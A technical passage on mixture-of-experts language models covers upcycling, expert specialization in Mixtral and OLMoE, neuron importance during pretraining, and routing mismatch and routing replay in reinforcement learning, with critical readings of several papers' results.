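Muennighoff and colleagues tested upcycling on a model closer to current ones. They made eight copies of each feed-forward network in OLMo-1B, a dense model already trained on 2 trillion tokens, and activated two copies per token. They trained the resulting mixture on another 610 billion tokens and, for comparison, trained a mixture of the same design from random weights on the same number.

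The model trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens, a quarter of the dense model's total, and began to pull ahead at around 600 billion. The figure in the T5 experiment was 120%, but that is a share of compute, not tokens. Here the share of compute is above 25%, because an upcycled layer runs two full-sized copies for each token and so the mixture uses more compute per token than OLMo-1B.

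They give several possible reasons for the gap. The T5 models used a different architecture and routing rule. OLMo-1B had also trained on far more text than is usual for its size, so its weights may already have been in a very good range for a dense model, leaving little room to explore. This fits the idea that the copies stay close to their shared starting point, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment compared losses and benchmark scores, not how similar the experts were.

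OLMoE's developers therefore trained it from scratch. They planned to use about 250% of the dense model's compute budget, well past the point where training from scratch had outperformed upcycling. Upcycling would also have tied them to the dense model's initialization and normalization choices, which had made training less stable.

### Mixtral and its nearly uniform routing

Mixtral 8x7B, released by Mistral AI in December 2023, is the best-known model that outsiders believe was upcycled. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) looked for experts that had specialized by subject and were surprised to find no obvious pattern. In the three layers they examined, the model routed tokens from physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy texts to the eight experts in very similar proportions. The proportions differed slightly only for a set of synthetic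 maths problems.

The routing still followed some patterns. Indentation in code always went to the same experts, and "self" in Python often went to one expert even when it took up several tokens. Consecutive tokens also shared their top expert more often than they would by chance.

| Layer | Consecutive tokens with the same top expert, range over eight kinds of text |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.6–14.9% |
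| 15 | 23.6–28.4% |
| 31 | 19.7–26.3% |
| Random routing | 12.5% |

These patterns show specialization only in routing. Even with eight identical experts, a random router could produce some of these patterns if neighbouring tokens have similar hidden states.

Muennighoff and colleagues measured the share of each domain's tokens that went to each expert in Mixtral and OLMoE. Uniform routing would give each Mixtral expert 25%, and the measured shares were close to that in every layer and domain. On specialized text, many of OLMoE's experts received shares far from uniform. OLMoE's experts were also more specialized by vocabulary. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's experts are more redundant because the model was upcycled from Mistral 7B, an earlier dense model, so all its experts started from the same local optimum.

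The comparison is imperfect because Mixtral has eight large experts per layer while OLMoE has 64 small ones, and the two were trained on different data. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the balancing loss limited specialization in earlier models such as Mixtral, but it can't be the only cause, since OLMoE was also trained with one and still specialized.

The upcycled OLMo-1B and its counterpart trained from scratch would make a much better comparison, because they have the same number of experts and the same training settings. Measuring domain specialization in both would show whether starting from identical copies reduces it.

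### Did Mixtral start from Mistral 7B?

The claim that Mixtral is upcycled comes from outside Mistral. Muennighoff and colleagues write in one place that Mixtral "reportedly" adopted upcycling and in another treat it as a fact, citing a post by Tianle Cai. DaehanKim raised the question in a Hugging Face discussion titled *did Mixtral start from Mistral or from-scratch?* The thread includes a post by Cai, who found a significant correlation between the weights of Mixtral and Mistral 7B and concluded that Mistral had reused the older model.

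Mistral's own descriptions of Mixtral do not establish whether it was trained from scratch or upcycled from a dense model. Mistral AI's announcement, *Mixtral of experts* (2023), says that the company pretrained the model on data from the open web and trained the experts and routers simultaneously. Both statements would be true in either case, since an upcycled model's copied experts and new routers also train together. In describing the architecture, Jiang and colleagues say that Mixtral has the same design as Mistral 7B except that each layer has eight feed-forward networks, but they do not say which weights it started from.

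Cai's evidence is good if the correlation is as strong as he implies. The neurons in a feed-forward network have no natural order, so two models trained separately would store similar neurons in different places, and their weights would hardly correlate entry by entry. A shared starting point is by far the simplest explanation for a strong correlation. If that explanation is right, the experts still carried a measurable trace of the dense network at the end of pretraining.

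Mixtral's weights are public, so anyone can check whether its experts began as copies of Mistral 7B's feed-forward networks by comparing each expert with the matching network. Comparing the experts with one another would show how far the copies had diverged.

### Making the copies different before training

If identical copies separate too slowly, a developer can make them different before training starts. This also gives the router a training signal from the start, since $E_1(x) - E_2(x)$ is no longer zero. But random changes damage what the dense network has learned.

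The simplest method is to add noise. For the upcycled version of Alibaba's open Qwen2 model family, the developers used random numbers to change about half of each feed-forward network. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this method by replacing a random 50% of the weights with draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. After 700 billion tokens, the model without noise was still slightly ahead, although the two seemed to be converging. Muennighoff and colleagues report that Komatsuzaki and colleagues also found no benefit from noise.

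Replacing individual weights at random, for example each with a 50% chance, damages practically every neuron, because each neuron has thousands of weights spread over the gate, up and down matrices. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) avoids this by picking a random fraction $r$ of the neurons for each expert and redrawing all of their weights, using statistics of the original matrices. It leaves the other neurons unchanged.

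With $r = 0.5$, each expert keeps half of the dense network's neurons intact, and any two experts share about a quarter of the original neurons. A token that depends on particular neurons will get a better result from an expert that still has them, so the router can start learning which experts suit which tokens from the first step. The initial split of tokens among experts may therefore partly reflect which neurons each expert happened to keep.

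Developers also still redraw individual weights. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) describes a model in which each weight of a routed expert has a 55% chance of being replaced by a random draw from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the original matrix. Two routed experts then share about 20% of their weights at the start. An extra expert that always runs remains an exact copy of the dense network, so the layer keeps all the original knowledge in one place.

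### Splitting a matrix into its singular components

Shan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SPRI*, create differences between experts from the dense network's own structure. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple components, each of which reads one input direction and writes to one output direction. Each component has a strength, called its singular value. Their method works as follows:

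1. Keep one exact copy of the dense network as a shared expert that runs for every token.
2. Copy the gate and up matrices into every routed expert unchanged.
3. Decompose the down matrix and divide its components, ordered by strength, into as many blocks as there are groups of experts. With eight routed experts and two active, there are four groups of two.
4. Build each expert's down matrix from its group's block, scale it down and add a little noise, so that the two experts in a group differ.

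The scaling makes every block's overall size (its Frobenius norm) 0.001 times that of the full matrix. Suppose the down matrix had only four components, with strengths 8, 4, 2 and 1, and each block held one of them. The matrix's norm would be $\sqrt{85} \approx 9.2$, so every block would start with the same norm, about 0.009. The strongest component would shrink by a factor of nearly 900 and the weakest by a factor of about 100.

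The routed experts therefore start as tiny corrections to the shared expert. For the first 10% of training, only their down matrices and the router learn.

They tested this on a speech model whose language part has 600 million parameters. They converted every fourth layer of that part and trained the model to translate English into 15 languages, using one pass through about 6,900 hours of speech. In the results table, KL measures how far the model's predictions are from those of the original dense model, with 0 meaning no difference. Diversity measures how much the routed experts differ, and BLEU, from 0 to 100, measures how closely a translation matches a reference.

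| Starting weights of the routed experts | KL | Diversity | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixture, dense model fine-tuned | 0 | – | 19.66 |
| Exact copies | 1.64 | 0.01% | 17.19 |
| Copies with added noise | 1.64 | 2% | 18.36 |
| Drop-Upcycling | 4.93 | 99.99% | 18.85 |
| SPRI | 0.12 | 88.02% | 22.24 |

Shan and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, but only if the model stays close to the dense one. The scores of the three older methods do rise with diversity, but all three methods did worse than fine-tuning the dense model.

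But the test handicaps exact copies. By the symmetry argument, a layer of exact copies with weights that sum to 1 should reproduce the dense model, which would give a KL of 0 instead of 1.64. The likely cause is the shared expert, which every method in the test includes. The layer adds the shared expert's output to the weighted sum of the routed ones, so with exact copies it computes

$$y = E(x) + q_1 E(x) + q_2 E(x) = 2E(x)$$

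or twice what the dense network computed. The SPRI experts start close to zero, so the layer's output is almost exactly $E(x)$.

The doubling still doesn't give the router any reason to prefer one copy, but the copies have to recover from a distorted start within a single pass through the data. Some of SPRI's lead of more than 5 BLEU points over exact copies probably comes from avoiding this distortion. A fairer baseline would halve the output or leave out the shared expert. Showing that the singular components themselves help would require comparing them with random corrections of the same small size.

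The diversity figures don't measure the share of weights that differ between experts. Drop-Upcycling scores 99.99% although each expert keeps some of its original neurons, and SPRI's experts score 88% although their gate and up matrices are identical. High diversity at the start also doesn't guarantee that experts will end up with different roles. One could test that here by counting how often the router sends tokens from each target language to each expert.

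### When the copies separate

OLMoE's public checkpoints cannot show when copies diverge, because the model started from random weights. The loss curves of the upcycled OLMo-1B do not show it either, because the loss can fall even if all the copies learn the same thing.

Someone could upcycle a public dense model, save a checkpoint every 50 steps or so at the start, and compare the copies directly. Neuron 7 in one expert corresponds to neuron 7 in every other, so their weights are comparable in a way that those of separately initialized experts are not. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in expert $i$'s weights since the copy, and $\bar\Delta$ the average change over all experts. The share of the movement that belongs to individual experts is

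$$D = \frac{\sum_i \|\Delta_i - \bar\Delta\|^2}{\sum_i \|\Delta_i\|^2}$$

If all copies learn the same thing, $D$ is 0. If eight copies make unrelated changes of equal size, it is about 0.875. In the single-neuron example, where the two copies start to move in opposite directions, it is 1 after the first step. Measuring each expert's similarity to the dense network would show how much of the original remains.

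Experts with different weights can still compute nearly the same function, so the test should also repeat the random-routing experiment of Xu and colleagues at each checkpoint. In an upcycled model that combines expert outputs with weights summing to 1, random routing does not change the loss at the start, because the experts are identical. Plotting the rise in loss at each checkpoint alongside the routing agreement between neighbouring checkpoints would show whether routing settles before the copies differ, as the symmetry argument suggests.

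## What keeps changing after routing has settled

Experts can keep changing how they process a token after its routing has settled. Upcycled models are the extreme case, because their routing may be stable from the first step, while the experts are still identical copies. It also happens in models trained from scratch. In the toy model with two one-neuron experts, the token (1, 0.1) went to expert 1 both before and after four training steps, so its routing overlap was 100%. The layer's output for that token still rose from 0.29 to 0.69, because the expert's weights and the router's weight on that expert had both grown.

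### How much a neuron contributes

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* follows this kind of change down to single neurons. A neuron here is one entry of the vector between an expert's input matrices and its down matrix. Its activation $a_i^e(t)$ on token $t$ multiplies one column $w_i^e$ of the down matrix, and the router's weight $p^e(t)$ then scales the result. The importance of neuron $i$ in expert $e$ on a collection of text $D$ is

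$$I_i^e(D) = \|w_i^e\| \sqrt{\sum_{t \in D} \big[p^e(t)\, a_i^e(t)\big]^2}$$

where $p^e(t)$ is 0 if the expert did not run. Suppose the column has length 2 and the expert runs for two of three tokens, with weights 0.5 and 0.25 and activations 2 and 4. Both products are 1, so the importance is $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.8$. If the router also sent the third token to this expert, the importance could rise without any change in the neuron, so the measure mixes routing with what the neuron does.

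In fully trained models, the measure does identify neurons that affect accuracy. The researchers removed the 10% of neurons in each layer that scored highest on written maths solutions. In the instruction-tuned OLMoE, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 68.2% to zero. Removing 10% at random lowered accuracy by at most 15.9 points on any task in any of six models. But the researchers tested each altered model only on the domain used to choose which neurons to remove, so the result does not show that these neurons matter only for maths.

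### Neuron rankings during pretraining

To see how importance changes, the researchers ran the same documents through 34 OLMoE checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 1.2 million, and seven OpenMoE checkpoints. The documents came from eleven groups, including maths, code and medicine. For each group and layer, they ranked the neurons by importance at each checkpoint and computed the rank correlation between neighbouring checkpoints, which is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated orders. They did the same for whole experts, summing the importance of each expert's neurons.

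| Checkpoints compared | OLMoE neurons | OLMoE experts | OpenMoE neurons | OpenMoE experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring (median) | 0.939 | 0.990 | 0.842 | 0.916 |
| First and last (mean) | 0.337 | 0.433 | 0.450 | 0.526 |

Between neighbouring checkpoints, the expert ranking was more stable than the neuron ranking in 99% of the OLMoE comparisons and 76% of the OpenMoE ones. The researchers conclude that neurons keep reorganizing while the experts look stable.

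That holds over short stretches, but over the whole run the order of OLMoE's experts changed almost as much as the order of its neurons. The checkpoints in this test are about 150 billion tokens apart on average. If the changes in successive intervals were independent, the correlation over the whole run would be roughly the product of the correlations for each interval. For the neurons, thirty-three intervals at 0.939 would give about 0.13, less than the observed 0.337, so some of the neuron changes probably reversed later. The same estimate for the experts gives about 0.7, well above the observed 0.433, so a few intervals, perhaps early ones, must have changed the experts much more than the median interval did.

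Summing over an expert also hides changes by construction. Take two experts with two neurons each.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron importance, first checkpoint | 5 and 1 | 3 and 2 |
| Neuron importance, second checkpoint | 1 and 5 | 2 and 3 |
| Expert total at both checkpoints | 6 | 5 |

The experts keep their order, but the order of the four neurons reverses, which gives a rank correlation of −1. Each expert may still compute exactly what it did before, as expert A would if its two neurons exchanged roles. A full exchange is unlikely in practice, but the correlation would also fall if one neuron's job gradually spread to several others. The neuron rankings therefore show that experts reorganize internally, but not that their functions change.

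### Reorganization with little movement of load

Neuron importance depends on routing, so the rankings might have changed only because tokens moved between experts. In 240 of 5,808 OLMoE comparisons and 27 of 264 OpenMoE comparisons, the neuron correlation was below 0.90 even though at most 5% of the routing load shifted between experts. On separate documents, 209 of the 240 and 22 of the 27 met both conditions again.

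So neurons can reorganize while the loads barely move. The result doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers selected cases that had both properties, and 209 of 240 shows only that the selection holds up on new text. Tokens can also change experts while the loads stay steady, which gives the neurons different inputs. Computing importance only on tokens that had the same experts at both checkpoints would rule out this explanation.

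In the selected cases, the researchers also split each neuron's change into two parts. Let $m$ be the expert's share of the layer's total importance and $q$ the neuron's share within its expert. The neuron's share of the layer is $mq$, and its change is

$$\Delta(mq) = \Delta m\;\bar q + \bar m\;\Delta q$$

where the bars denote averages over the two checkpoints. If an expert's share rises from 0.4 to 0.5 while a neuron's share within it falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the first part is +0.04 and the second is −0.09. In the median case, the second part, redistribution within the expert, made up 78% of the combined size of the two parts in OLMoE and 65% in OpenMoE. Choosing cases with steady loads favours this outcome, however, because an expert's share of importance depends partly on its load.

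Some of the measured change is noise from the choice of documents. For the 1% of OLMoE neurons whose share of the layer's importance changed most, the direction of change was the same on the second set of documents 89% of the time. For all changes, the figure was 71%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. So the large changes are mostly real, but many of the small ones may not be.

### Neurons for different domains

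Another analysis compared the most important 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each group of text at every checkpoint. In OLMoE after 20 billion tokens, two separate samples from the same group shared 70.5% of these neurons on average, and samples from different groups shared 20.8%. This gap stayed between 48 and 50 percentage points for the rest of pretraining. In OpenMoE, it was between 30 and 35 points from the first checkpoint, at 200 billion tokens, to the last.

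Domains therefore use distinct neurons by the time OLMoE's routing reaches its first measured level, and the degree of separation hardly changes afterwards. The researchers infer from the low correlation between the first and last neuron rankings that the neurons serving each domain keep changing, even though the separation stays about as strong. However, the correlation covers all the neurons in a layer, and most of them are outside any top set. Comparing the top maths neurons at 20 billion tokens with those at the end of training would test the inference directly.

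Part of the separation comes from the choice of experts, since an expert's neurons can matter only on tokens routed to it. The separation also depends on which neurons within each expert are in the sets. If each expert had contributed the same number of neurons but those neurons had been picked at random, the overlap within a domain would have been 30 to 56 points lower, depending on the model and checkpoint.

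Another part of the 50-point gap may need no training, because different kinds of text contain different words. In *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026) trained a small English–German model with eight experts per mixture layer and measured how much the router's weights revealed about whether a word tested vocabulary, grammar or sentence structure. In the layer where the link was strongest, the trained model scored 0.115, a router frozen at its untrained weights scored about a quarter of that (0.027), and random routing scored 0.002. A router can thus sort tokens into linguistically meaningful groups before any expert has learned a matching skill. Measuring the neuron sets in a randomly initialized copy of OLMoE would show how much of the gap comes from training.

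### The path of a text after its loss levels off

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied what changes inside OLMoE once it predicts a text well in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*. In grokking, a model's performance on new problems improves long after its training loss has stopped falling. Earlier studies had mostly found it in small networks trained many times on the same simple data.

Li and colleagues used ten checkpoints, about a tenth of the run apart, and 10,000 training texts from each of four domains: maths, code, commonsense and organic chemistry. They count a text as memorized from the first checkpoint at which its loss is below a threshold and stays within 0.05 of its final value. "Memorized" is a little misleading because, as they acknowledge, the loss on a text can level off before the model has trained on it. This can happen because OLMoE's training repeated little of its data.

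They describe a text's path through the experts as follows:

1. In each layer, average the router's weights over all the tokens in the text.
2. Rank the experts by this average, and keep the highest until their weights add up to more than 0.7.
3. Join the ranked lists from all 16 layers into one sequence.
4. Define the distance between two texts as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other.

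Early in pretraining, most texts took nearly identical paths through the experts. The paths then diverged as the model learned. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, their paths moved closer together again. This happened in all four domains, both for texts whose loss levelled off after 125,000 steps (about 10% of the run) and for those that took 245,000 (about 20%). The paths of maths texts and code texts did not move closer to each other, so the paths were not converging across all text. A 55-million-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained on about 25 billion tokens behaved the same way.

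A second measure compares neighbouring layers for a single text. Li and colleagues average each layer's router rows, weighted by the routing weights, and compute the cosine similarity between the averages of successive layers. They report that paths became smoother by this measure after the loss levelled off. Their printed formula gives smoother paths lower values, but they interpret higher values as smoother in their results, so the sign is wrong in one of the two. The measure also assumes router rows from different layers are directly comparable.

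### Paths as a sign of generalization

Li and colleagues present both measures as ways to monitor generalization with little compute. To test this, they lightly fine-tuned the checkpoints to follow instructions and compared benchmark accuracy with the path measures. Across the four domains, accuracy correlated with path distance at −0.93 to −0.98 and with smoothness at 0.92 to 0.99. Training loss had no consistent relation to accuracy.

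These correlations are less impressive than they look. Li and colleagues computed them only over checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, so anything that changed steadily during that period, including the step number, would also correlate strongly. The number of checkpoints was probably very small, since both rank correlations for maths are 0.9487 in absolute value, which four checkpoints with one tie can produce.

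The evidence for a delay between memorization and generalization has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues grouped test questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them reliably, so the grouping itself produces a jump in accuracy at that checkpoint. They then paired each group with training texts on similar subjects. The fall in path distance is a more reliable finding because it does not depend on the grouping or the pairing.

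### Shorter distances under settled routing

These results are compatible with early saturation, even though paths kept changing long after most of OLMoE's expert choices were in place. Saturation compares a token's experts with that token's own final experts, whereas path distance compares different texts at the same checkpoint. Either measure can therefore be high or low regardless of the other.

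A path can change even when no token changes experts. Suppose that in one layer the first text has an average weight of 0.5 on expert 3 and 0.25 on expert 8, and the second has 0.5 on expert 3 and 0.25 on expert 12. Each path includes two experts, and the distance between them is 1. If the router later raises the average weight on expert 3 to 0.75 for both texts, while each token keeps the same eight experts, each path contains only expert 3 and the distance is 0.

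Many expert choices were also not yet final, particularly in OLMoE's early layers, which settle last. Li and colleagues found that the paths of related texts converged most in these early layers, with the largest late changes in layers 0 to 3, while in the last layer the paths moved further apart.

Li and colleagues also found that the router's weights converged fastest by their measure, scoring 0.151, compared with 0.083 for attention and 0.063 for the experts. This is the best available support for *Ban&Pick*'s premise that routers converge before experts do, but the measure uses only the overall size of the weights. Weights that changed from (3, 4) to (4, 3) would count as not having moved, because their size would still be 5.

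### Silencing one expert

Jha and colleagues tested how much each finished model depends on its individual experts. For each expert in every layer, they set that expert's weights to zero, left the router and the other experts unchanged, and measured how much the loss rose on held-out text. They used the median rise as a measure of functional specialization. They note that early stable routing does not guarantee such specialization, because experts that receive different tokens can still learn similar functions.

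Repeating the training text 32 times instead of once increased the effect of silencing an expert by a factor of 1.1 in an 80-million-parameter model with 16 experts and by a factor of 2.3 with 128. Expert size made no clear difference. The effect was larger to begin with in models with fewer experts, but much of that difference arises because each expert handles more tokens. With four active experts per token, each of 16 experts handles a quarter of the tokens on average, and each of 128 handles a thirty-second, so silencing one of the 16 affects eight times as many tokens.

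The test shows that an expert's output matters, but not that it is unique. If two experts are exact copies and the router sends a token to the first, silencing the first still raises the loss, because the router doesn't send the token to the second instead. Sending the tokens to another expert, as Yoon and colleagues did, is a better test of whether the experts' functions differ. The knockouts also used only the last checkpoint of each run, so they can't show when the experts specialized or whether specialization grew after routing stabilized.

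Dropout lowered the knockout cost at every rate of repetition in the 200-million-parameter models, and it greatly reduced overfitting to repeated text. Its effect on routing is unclear because Jha and colleagues contradict themselves. In the main text, they write that models with dropout had less stable routing at 64 repetitions, but in the next sentence and in their conclusion, they write that dropout did not affect routing stability. In a figure caption, they write that stability rose with the dropout rate. The first and last claims could both be true if 64 repetitions were an exception, but neither is consistent with dropout having no effect.

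The runs also give only a coarse measure of stability, because checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in runs of about 3,800 steps. The "end-of-training" figure averages two intervals that together cover about half the run. It is therefore still unclear whether dropout steadies routing.

The effect of dropout on routing matters for the paper's main inference, that overfitting comes from the functions experts learn and not from fixed routing. Dropout reduced overfitting, and the inference holds if routing stayed the same or became more stable. If dropout loosened the routing, that might explain the reduction instead.

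### Selected experts that contribute little

An expert can also receive a token and produce an output close to zero, as Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They therefore identify what an expert does from the vector it adds to the hidden state. An expert could keep receiving exactly the same tokens throughout training and still change its function, if it began producing large outputs for different tokens among them.

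Herbst and colleagues automatically labeled hundreds of experts and concluded that they perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than specializing in broad subjects or simply detecting particular words. If each expert has one such task, researchers could label the experts at several checkpoints to see whether their tasks stay the same.

In the finished models, experts held important neurons for several domains at once. In the instruction-tuned OLMoE, each domain had an unusually large presence in about 17% of the experts. Those experts held 72% of the neurons important to that domain alone, and the router sent them a larger share of that domain's tokens than of other domains' tokens. An expert's role in one domain could therefore grow while its role in another shrank, with little change in the set of tokens it received.

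OpenMoE suggests that this division among experts can shift late in training. Between 200 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens, the share of each domain's exclusive neurons that were in its favoured experts rose from 49% to 63%, so the domains became concentrated in fewer experts. In OLMoE, the share stayed between 67% and 73% from the first checkpoint through post-training. OpenMoE changed its data and objective partway through training, which may have caused some of the shift.

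## How fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the routing

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining but changes a model's abilities quickly. Muennighoff and colleagues tuned OLMoE on about 608,000 instruction examples (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then on 60,800 comparisons between better and worse answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO). Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 3% to 40.5% after SFT and to 45.5% after DPO. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it rose from 22.4% to 54.8% over the two stages. The model's routing seems to have changed much less.

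### Tuning without a balancing loss

Muennighoff and colleagues switched off the balancing loss during tuning, which gave slightly better average scores than leaving it on. They still computed the loss, which is 8 for perfectly even routing. It was about 12.2 on the tuning data both before and after tuning, but rose from 13.85 to 14.85 on code from GitHub.

If each expert's average softmax weight is proportional to its load, those two values for code correspond to about 37 and 34 equally used experts out of 64. Tuning thus concentrated code on slightly fewer experts, perhaps because a quarter of the instruction examples were about coding. But even where loads stayed steady, the same tokens could be going to different experts than before.

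*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* compares successive releases of two open models, the January 2025 version of OLMoE and Instella, by running the same documents through each release. Instella has 64 routed experts in each of its 26 mixture layers and activates six of them per token. The table gives the median rank correlation of neuron and expert importance between releases.

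| Step | OLMoE neurons | OLMoE experts | Instella neurons | Instella experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to SFT | 0.972 | 0.989 | 0.853 | 0.915 |
| SFT to DPO | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| DPO to final release | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Nearly all the change came with SFT. In Instella, SFT changed the neuron ranking more than either of the two pretraining steps before it, with a mean correlation of 0.849, compared with 0.917 and 0.930 for the pretraining steps. The small changes after SFT were mostly inconsistent. Instella's later changes within experts, measured on one set of documents, correlated at only 0.15 and 0.18 with the same changes measured on a separate set.

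When Instella's experts were ranked by how many tokens each received, the base and SFT rankings had a correlation of 0.788, well below the 0.908 for the experts' summed importance. So the token loads shifted more than the contributions did. The test documents were plain text without the chat formatting that tuned models normally see, so routing may have changed more on conversations.

### A change of training text

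Expert loads can change much more when pretraining continues on different data. The nearest example among the open runs is OpenMoE, which switched both its data and its objective at 780 billion tokens. The correlation between its expert loads at 200 billion and at 1.1 trillion tokens was only 0.190. OLMoE trained on a steady data mix, and the correlation between its loads at 20 billion tokens and at the end of pretraining was 0.543, though that stretch was more than five times as long. Over 80 billion tokens late in the training of OLMoE's second version, the correlation was 0.991.

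The switch is a plausible cause of OpenMoE's low correlation, but the comparison covers the whole run and does not isolate the switch's effect. Rank correlations also exaggerate changes when loads are nearly equal. If four experts receive 25.3%, 25.1%, 24.9% and 24.7% of the selections and further training reverses their order, the rank correlation is −1, although only 0.8% of the selections need to move. OpenMoE's capacity limit makes its loads more even, so small shifts may change its ranking considerably. A correlation of 0.190 is therefore compatible with the stable routing that Xue and colleagues saw for two word pieces across the switch.

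### Why reinforcement learning reacts to small changes

In reinforcement learning, a language model trains on its own responses. It generates several for each problem, and a checker scores the answers. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in responses that scored above the group's average and lowers it for the others. Most of the experiments below build on one such method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

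Generating responses is slow, so developers often reuse a batch for several updates. By the later updates, the model differs from the one that wrote the text. An importance ratio corrects for this:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid c_t)}$$

Here $y_t$ is a token, $c_t$ is the text before it, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities under the old and the current weights. The token contributes

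$$\min\big(w_t A,\ \text{clip}(w_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.27)\, A\big)$$

to the quantity that training maximizes. $A$, the advantage, is positive for a response that did better than average and negative for one that did worse, and the clip keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.27. Without it, one batch could push a probability too far.

A tiny update can make the ratio jump in a mixture model, whereas it changes the ratio only slightly in a dense model. For example, suppose a layer uses two experts per token and rescales their weights to sum to 1. Each expert outputs a single number, which is 2 for expert 1, 1 for expert 3 and −2 for expert 4. The next token is "yes" with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the layer's output.

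| Weights | Score of expert 3 | Score of expert 1 | Score of expert 4 | Experts used | Output $s$ | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 3 and 1 | 1.27 | 0.781 |
| New | 2 | 1.000 | 1.001 | 3 and 4 | 0.19 | 0.548 |

One score rose by 0.002, and the importance ratio fell to 0.548/0.781 = 0.70. If "yes" is part of a bad response, the clip removes its gradient because the ratio is already below 0.8, even though training has not yet taught the model to avoid the token. If the scores had moved the other way, the ratio would be 1.42, and a token in a good response would lose its gradient because its probability would seem to have risen enough.

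A swap at the cutoff has less effect when more experts are active. If expert 4 replaced expert 1 at 4% of the total weight, the probability would fall from 0.781 to 0.752, a ratio of 0.96. But a token passes through many layers, and if six such swaps all pushed the output in the same direction, the ratio would be 0.74. Swaps that pushed in random directions would partly cancel.

### One set of weights in two programs

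Routing can differ between generating a response and training on it, even before any update to the model. Developers usually generate responses with one program, optimized for speed, and train with another. Small numerical differences between the two programs can change which expert is selected when two experts have nearly equal scores.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how much routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B differs between the program that generates text and the program that trains the model. They generated answers to 2,048 maths problems in the first program, then ran the same text through the second with identical weights. The two programs chose at least one different expert in about 10% of routing decisions, counting one decision per token per layer. 94% of tokens were routed differently in at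 least one layer, and the average token was routed differently in about six.

If the differences had occurred independently in each of the model's 48 layers, more than 99% of tokens would have had at least one. The differences therefore cluster on some tokens, perhaps those with many near-ties between experts or those whose hidden states had already changed because an earlier layer used a different expert.

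The generation and training programs also assigned different probabilities to tokens. Ma and colleagues estimated a KL divergence of 0.0015 between the two sets of probabilities for the mixture model, compared with 0.0006 for a smaller dense model. When they forced the training program to use the experts chosen during generation, the divergence fell to 0.00075, and the share of tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two fell about tenfold. Differences in routing therefore account for most of the extra mismatch in the mixture model, though the two models also differ in size.

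### Replaying the recorded experts

This correction, rollout routing replay, works as follows:

1. While the model writes a response, record which experts each token uses in every layer.
2. During training, ignore the training program's own top-k choice and use the recorded set $S$.
3. Compute the weights from the current scores, but only over that set: $q_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_{j \in S} e^{z_j}$.
4. Update the router and the recorded experts as usual.

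In the toy layer, replay would keep experts 3 and 1 after the update, and the ratio would return to 1. The router could still learn to weight the two experts differently.

Ma and colleagues compared replay with truncated importance sampling (TIS), which multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its probabilities in the two programs, capped at 2. They trained for up to 180 steps with one update per batch and reported the best average score on four maths benchmarks.

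| Starting model | Method | Best average score | Training collapsed at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO | 62.2 | 60 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO with TIS | 66.2 | 105 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO with replay | 71.8 | – |
| Base Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO | 61.7 | 105 |
| Base Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO with TIS | 69.2 | – |
| Base Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO with replay | 70.7 | – |

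In the first run, after step 60, the programs' results differed by more than a factor of two on over 10% of tokens. With replay, this share stayed below 0.01%. Replay also prevented a collapse on a software-engineering task and in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a second mixture-of-experts model. This is good evidence that replay can stabilize training, although the scores are the best of many evaluations from single runs.

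Routing replay is not always necessary. *Relax* (2026), a paper on a reinforcement-learning system, reports that replay reduced the mismatch in token probabilities on Qwen3-30B-A3B by about 38%, but runs with and without it followed the same reward curve. Measurements of how much replay slows training differ. *Relax* reports a 32% longer training step in the widely used veRL software and 1.9% in its own system, while Ma and colleagues measured 3.45% in veRL. The gap in the veRL figures probably reflects different ways of moving the recorded routes between processors.

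### What fixed routes leave out

Replay corrects the ratio by preventing some learning. In the toy layer, the current router would select expert 4, but replay sends the token's gradient to expert 1. Jin and colleagues prove that the gradient under replay can differ from the gradient under the current router's selections, a difference they call a bias.

Whether replay biases the gradient depends on the goal. Replay gives the right gradient for the computation that produced the response, because it uses the recorded experts, while the current router's choice gives the right gradient for the model as it now runs. The proof shows that the two gradients can differ but doesn't bound the gap in practice. If 10% of Qwen3's routing decisions each differ in one of eight experts, replay changes just over 1% of the token-to-expert assignments. That share grows as the router moves away from the recorded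 routes.

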